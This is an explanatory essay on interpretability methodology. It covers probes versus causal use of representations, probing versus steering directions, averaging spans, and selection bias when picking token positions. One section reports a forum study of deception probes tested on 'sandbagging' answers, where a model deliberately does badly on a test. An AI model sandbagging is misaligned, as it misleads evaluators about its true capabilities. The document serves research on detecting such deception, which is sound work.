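Comparing probes can identify the position where a concept is easiest to read, but the model may not use the information there. The model has no access to the probe, which a researcher trains on labelled texts. Later layers may take the same information from an earlier token, or ignore it.

### Two standards for a readout

Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether the model uses the position that reads best. A readout is faithful by one standard if a probe recovers the concept from it in new texts. A stricter standard requires that changing the vector at that position changes the model's behaviour.

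Many applications only need detection, which supports the first standard. A filter for angry letters works equally well whether or not the model uses the vector that the filter reads. The stricter standard can also reject good readouts when the information is spread over many tokens. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Qwen3-235B counted variables more accurately when the 100 filler tokens before its answer named animals than when they listed Fibonacci numbers. Copying the vector of a single animal token into the Fibonacci run recovered none of the advantage, but copying the whole span recovered it. Similarly, probes found no signal at any single position but reached 70% accuracy on the mean over the span.

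The case for the stricter standard is that a probe learns anything that predicts the label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that what the probe learns may only accompany the concept, and that later layers may never use it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested a truth probe by splitting its direction into features that a second network had learned. Removing features chosen partly for how active they were changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases. Removing the features best aligned with the probe changed it about a third as often.

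A detector only needs a position where the concept can be read well. Explaining how the model works, or expecting a direction to steer it, requires evidence that the model uses the representation at that position.

### A rhyme that most models read elsewhere

The two standards led to different conclusions in an experiment on rhyming couplets by Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?* They gave models a first line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," followed by a newline, and let them write the second. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word the model would write, and tested them on 200. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, probes at the newline did far better than probes at the tokens after it, so the newline looks like where the model plans its rhyme.

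Ma and Rui then replaced the newline's vector, one layer at a time, with the vector from a line that called for a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the second lines followed the new rhyme (the 95% interval is wide, from 48% to 78%, because there were only five pairs of prompts). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did at any layer. Replacing the vector at "fright" did redirect the rhyme in those two models.

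A newline can attend to the word before it and so pick up its sound, even if no later token reads the sound from there. This would explain the good probe scores in all three models. The newline could still serve as a backup, because the patched newline indicated one rhyme while the untouched word "fright" indicated another, and the result only shows which position Qwen3 and Llama follow when the two conflict.

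Other positions pass both tests. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B trivia questions with its own answers and had it state its confidence. Adding a high-confidence direction at the newline after the answer raised the stated confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. The same intervention one token later had no effect. When they swapped newline vectors between questions, a vector from a low-confidence answer lowered the confidence stated for a high-confidence answer more than a vector from another high-confidence answer did. The newline therefore carries confidence as well as the content of the answer. Replacing its vector with an average only partly disrupted the ratings, perhaps because the model can get the same information in other ways.

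A probe can also miss a position the model uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model trained to count objects. When they copied one object's token in the middle layers from a picture of two objects into a picture of one, the model's count changed to two, even though probes decoded the count poorly from such tokens. In the last layers, probes decoded the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying the token had no effect. This was a vision model without a causal mask, so the layers and tokens involved won't correspond to those of a language model. Still, a search by AUROC alone could miss useful positions in either kind of model.

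### The word that is about to be written

Even when a model uses a position, it may use it for something other than the concept. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) studies probes that predict a model's final answer from its written reasoning. On a synthetic puzzle with several candidate answers, the probe for Qwen3.5-4B had an accuracy of 18.2%, which is chance level, sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named the final answer. Its accuracy was 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before.

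This position might read best only because the model is about to write the word. To test this, they took the token just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, in cases where it had not yet named the right one. At that token they trained two probes of the same kind, one to predict the next candidate mentioned and the other to predict the final answer. The first was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, close to its chance level of 18.6%. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar gap.

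This result doesn't hold in every setting. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about exam questions, the final answer was easier to read than the next mention with a different type of probe. Han and colleagues changed the model, task, positions and probe together, so it's unclear which change reversed the order. In practice, when extracting a concept such as sympathy, a good score just before a word like "sorry" may reflect the upcoming word rather than the concept.

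### The best probe and the best steering direction

The best direction for reading a concept can differ from the best one for changing it, even at a single position. Suppose vectors have two coordinates, and complaints average 1 higher than neutral texts on both. Within each class, the first coordinate has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25. The mean difference is (1, 1). The discriminant divides each coordinate's difference by its variance, giving (0.25, 4), so it relies almost entirely on the less noisy coordinate. If the coordinates are normally distributed, the discriminant has an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.75 for the mean difference. But if the model's reply depends mainly on the first coordinate, pushing along the discriminant will hardly affect the reply.

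In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker tested a family of directions between these two extremes. As before, a larger $\lambda$ moves the direction towards the mean difference. They express $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per coordinate.

A direction could appear to steer well just because it disturbs the model more. They therefore measured the side effect of each intervention on 200 neutral sentences,

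$$K=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x)\bigr),$$

where $N$ is the set of sentences, and $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the model's next-token probabilities without and with steering. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is zero if steering leaves the probabilities unchanged. For each model and concept, they compared all directions at the strength that produced the same $K$. This equalises the disturbance on neutral text, though not necessarily on the task.

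At the main layer of each model, probes worked best near $\lambda=\tau$, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. Steering worked best with $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda=\tau$ had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. In Gemma, the mean difference steered truthfulness well even though it barely detected it (AUROC 0.596).

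The claim that the two roles separate in 59 of 60 cases comes from testing six directions in each combination of ten layers, three models and two concepts. For probing and for steering, Sadeghi and Becker took the best direction and any others within one standard error of it. They counted the roles as separate if one end of the steering range lay further towards the mean difference than the same end of the probing range, and the other end lay at least as far towards it.

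| Position of the two ranges | Combinations |
|---|---|
| No overlap, steering closer to the mean difference | 55 |
| Some overlap, steering range extends further | 4 |
| Identical | 1 |

The exception is truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer the model at all. In the other 59 combinations the ranges were in the predicted order, and in 55 of those they didn't overlap. The 60 results are not independent, because neighbouring layers of a model share most of their content and all the layers processed the same texts.

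The sweep did not directly test which position to read, since every direction came from the last token. A token with a high AUROC may still be a good source for a steering direction, provided the researcher uses a direction closer to the mean difference. But the result undermines the practice of ranking positions by AUROC and then steering with a direction from the top one. AUROC measures how well the best probe separates the texts at each position, while steering depends on a different direction, and the positions could rank differently on that direction. This is consistent with Agarwal's readouts, whose detection scores predicted steering poorly.

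The best probe and the best steering direction may have differed partly because they were tested at different positions. For sentiment, the main experiment read a review of up to 120 words but steered at the end of a shorter prompt. In a control, Sadeghi and Becker read and steered the same prompt at the same last token. The best probe and the best steering direction still differed in all three models, so the difference in positions cannot fully explain the result. The advantage of an intermediate direction over the mean difference had been 27% to 56%, but in the control it fell to 31% in Qwen and disappeared in Llama and Gemma.

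### A banned concept, early or throughout

The readout can also change what a study concludes about the model. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) asked whether a concept stays active inside a model told to avoid it. They combined 17 concepts with 136 contexts, such as "Describe an arctic environment." They presented each context by itself, with a ban ("Do not mention white bear."), with a request to include the concept, and with two other kinds of ban. At every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they measured how much higher a probe for the concept scored with the ban than without it.

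| Readout | Layer with the largest difference | Without ban | With ban | Across the other layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 3 | 0.389 | 0.667 | fades in deeper layers |
| Mean over all tokens | 1 | 0.160 | 0.792 | stays high almost throughout |
| Tokens of the concept's name | 4 | 0.073 | 0.883 | stays high |

Researchers who read only the last token might conclude that the model briefly registers the banned concept and then suppresses it, whereas mean pooling on the same prompts suggests that the concept persists.

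The wording of the prompts could explain both effects more simply. The sample ban ends right after "white bear", while the request to include it ends "in the description." At layer 3, where the last-token effect peaked, the request scored 0.366, lower than prompts that didn't mention the concept. The early effect may therefore come from how close the last token is to the name. The mean always includes the name's tokens, whose vectors carry the word through every layer. Its lasting effect shows that the prompt contains the words, but not that the model keeps the concept active while it writes.

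Bans that described the concept without naming it also had a lasting effect under mean pooling, but the descriptions contained related words such as "arctic". The evidence from behaviour is slight. After a direct ban, the model's texts were closer in meaning to the concept than without a ban, by 0.012 on a similarity scale. They were closer still after a ban on something unrelated, such as flowers, perhaps partly because some of those texts named the concept. Ramnauth and Scassellati acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and doesn't establish what role these representations play.

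### A deception probe with two averaging spans

A 2026 forum report by a single author gives a smaller example. Probes trained to separate honest from deceptive role-playing had ranked answers backwards on another dataset, in which some answers were "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test). The author suspected that the cause was the difference in format between free dialogue and multiple-choice answers, and so replaced each of 912 test answers with a fixed sentence stating only the option chosen. The author trained a separate probe on 287 role-playing examples for each averaging span. The table shows the AUROC in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

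| Tokens averaged | Original answer | Fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

Standardising the format seems to reduce the problem with the first span but cause one with the second. The two changes differed by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448), so chance variation among the test answers is unlikely to explain the difference.

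The author followed good practice by choosing the four-token span on a different Llama model and fixing the analysis before running this test. However, the final test covers only one small model and one replacement sentence. In an earlier trial on Gemma-2-9B, the sentence had almost no effect when activations were averaged over the whole answer. The sentence also removed the reasoning on which an answer's label was based, so it changed more than the format. The most serious problem is that the exam a question came from was enough to predict the label with an AUROC of 0.946. The same pattern appeared within each exam, but one exam had only 21 deceptive answers and another only 29 honest ones. The report is therefore weak evidence about how models represent deception, though it is good evidence that the averaging span can reverse a comparison.

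### Why the best of many positions looks too good

A researcher who tries many positions and reports the highest score will overstate how well that position performs, because it was chosen partly for chance errors in its favor. Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative test texts, and no position contains any information about the concept. Each AUROC then varies around 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.041. If the errors are independent, the best score will on average be above 0.5, by an amount that grows with the number of positions tried.

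| Scores compared | Expected best AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.58 |
| 600 (20 positions at 30 layers) | 0.63 |

Choosing the best-scoring position also inflates the score when the concept is present. If five positions all have a true AUROC of 0.80, the highest measured AUROC among them will average about 0.84. The inflation is usually smaller in practice because neighbouring positions and layers make similar errors, but many of the differences between sensible readouts are only 0.01 or 0.02.

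The remedy is to split the texts into three parts, train the probes on the first, choose the position on the second and report the chosen position's score on the third. This score isn't biased by the choice, because the third part had no influence on it. If there are too few texts for a three-way split, nested cross-validation also avoids the bias by repeating the choice inside each training portion. The layer, averaging span and probe settings should be chosen the same way. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* chooses its layer by cross-validation on the training texts alone, and keeps paired texts together.

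Published measurements of this bias cover only the choice of layer, and they vary widely. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), choosing among 12 layers on the test data raised the average accuracy on each task by only 0.001 to 0.019. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models of brain recordings, found an average inflation of 0.034 and a maximum of 0.191. In nine of its 36 comparisons, a middle layer appeared to beat the model's output only because the researchers had picked that layer on the test data. Choosing a position on the test data creates the same bias, and there are often far more positions than layers to choose from.

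### Four checks on one result

Suppose a researcher has 500 complaints and 500 neutral messages, and searches several positions and layers of a chat model to find where the two are easiest to tell apart. The best result comes from the marker that opens the reply (position 11 in the harpsichord example) at layer 14, with an AUROC of 0.90 on separate test texts. All numbers in this example are invented. Four checks help establish what that score means.

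To test whether a flexible probe or a long search produced a score of 0.90, the researcher shuffles the labels at random, repeats the entire search, and records the best probe's test score. Over 200 repetitions, these scores should centre on 0.5. If the highest is 0.57, neither the probe's flexibility nor the length of the search explains the 0.90. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used 200 such repetitions per layer because its probes, with 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples, could fit any labels perfectly. This check cannot detect a biased dataset, such as one where text length predicts the label, because shuffling breaks that link too.

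As a baseline that doesn't use the model, a researcher can train a small classifier on only the number of tokens in each message and the identity of its last token. If its AUROC is 0.54, these two features explain little of the probe's performance. If it is 0.84, most of the probe's performance may come from complaints being longer or ending in exclamation marks. The researcher should then compare complaints and neutral messages of similar length that end in the same token. If the probe's AUROC drops to 0.70 on these messages, 0.70 is the better estimate of its performance.

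To test whether the direction from position 11 transfers to another position, the researcher applies it to the vectors at position 9, the full stop of the message. The researcher also trains a new probe at position 9.

| Direction from 11, tested at 9 | New probe at 9 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.89 | both positions share a direction |
| 0.58 | 0.89 | both predict the label, but along different directions |
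| 0.52 | 0.53 | a linear probe finds the information only after the message |

The second outcome would be a reason to suspect that position 11 reflects a planned expression of sympathy. Messages that involve complaint without sympathy, or sympathy without complaint, can be used to test this. A failed transfer alone doesn't show that the concept is missing at position 9.

To test whether the model uses the position where the probe reads, the researcher runs "My harpsichord sounds awful." and replaces the vector at position 11, layer 14, with the one from "My harpsichord sounds wonderful." If sympathetic replies fall from 90% to 30%, the model uses something at that position. To help identify what it uses, the researcher can swap in a vector from a different complaint, which should leave the replies sympathetic, as in Kumaran and colleagues' swaps between answers of equal confidence. Making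 the original replacement at position 10 instead shows whether the effect is specific to position 11. Near the end of the network, however, a swap at position 11 will almost certainly change the reply, because the model predicts the reply's first word directly from that vector.

If nothing changes, the researcher should replace positions 9 to 11 together, in case the model combines them. The researcher should also try the swap at "awful" in an early layer, where it ought to work. If that swap fails too, the intervention is probably at fault. Han and colleagues drew no conclusions about what their models use from their own interventions, which failed such checks.
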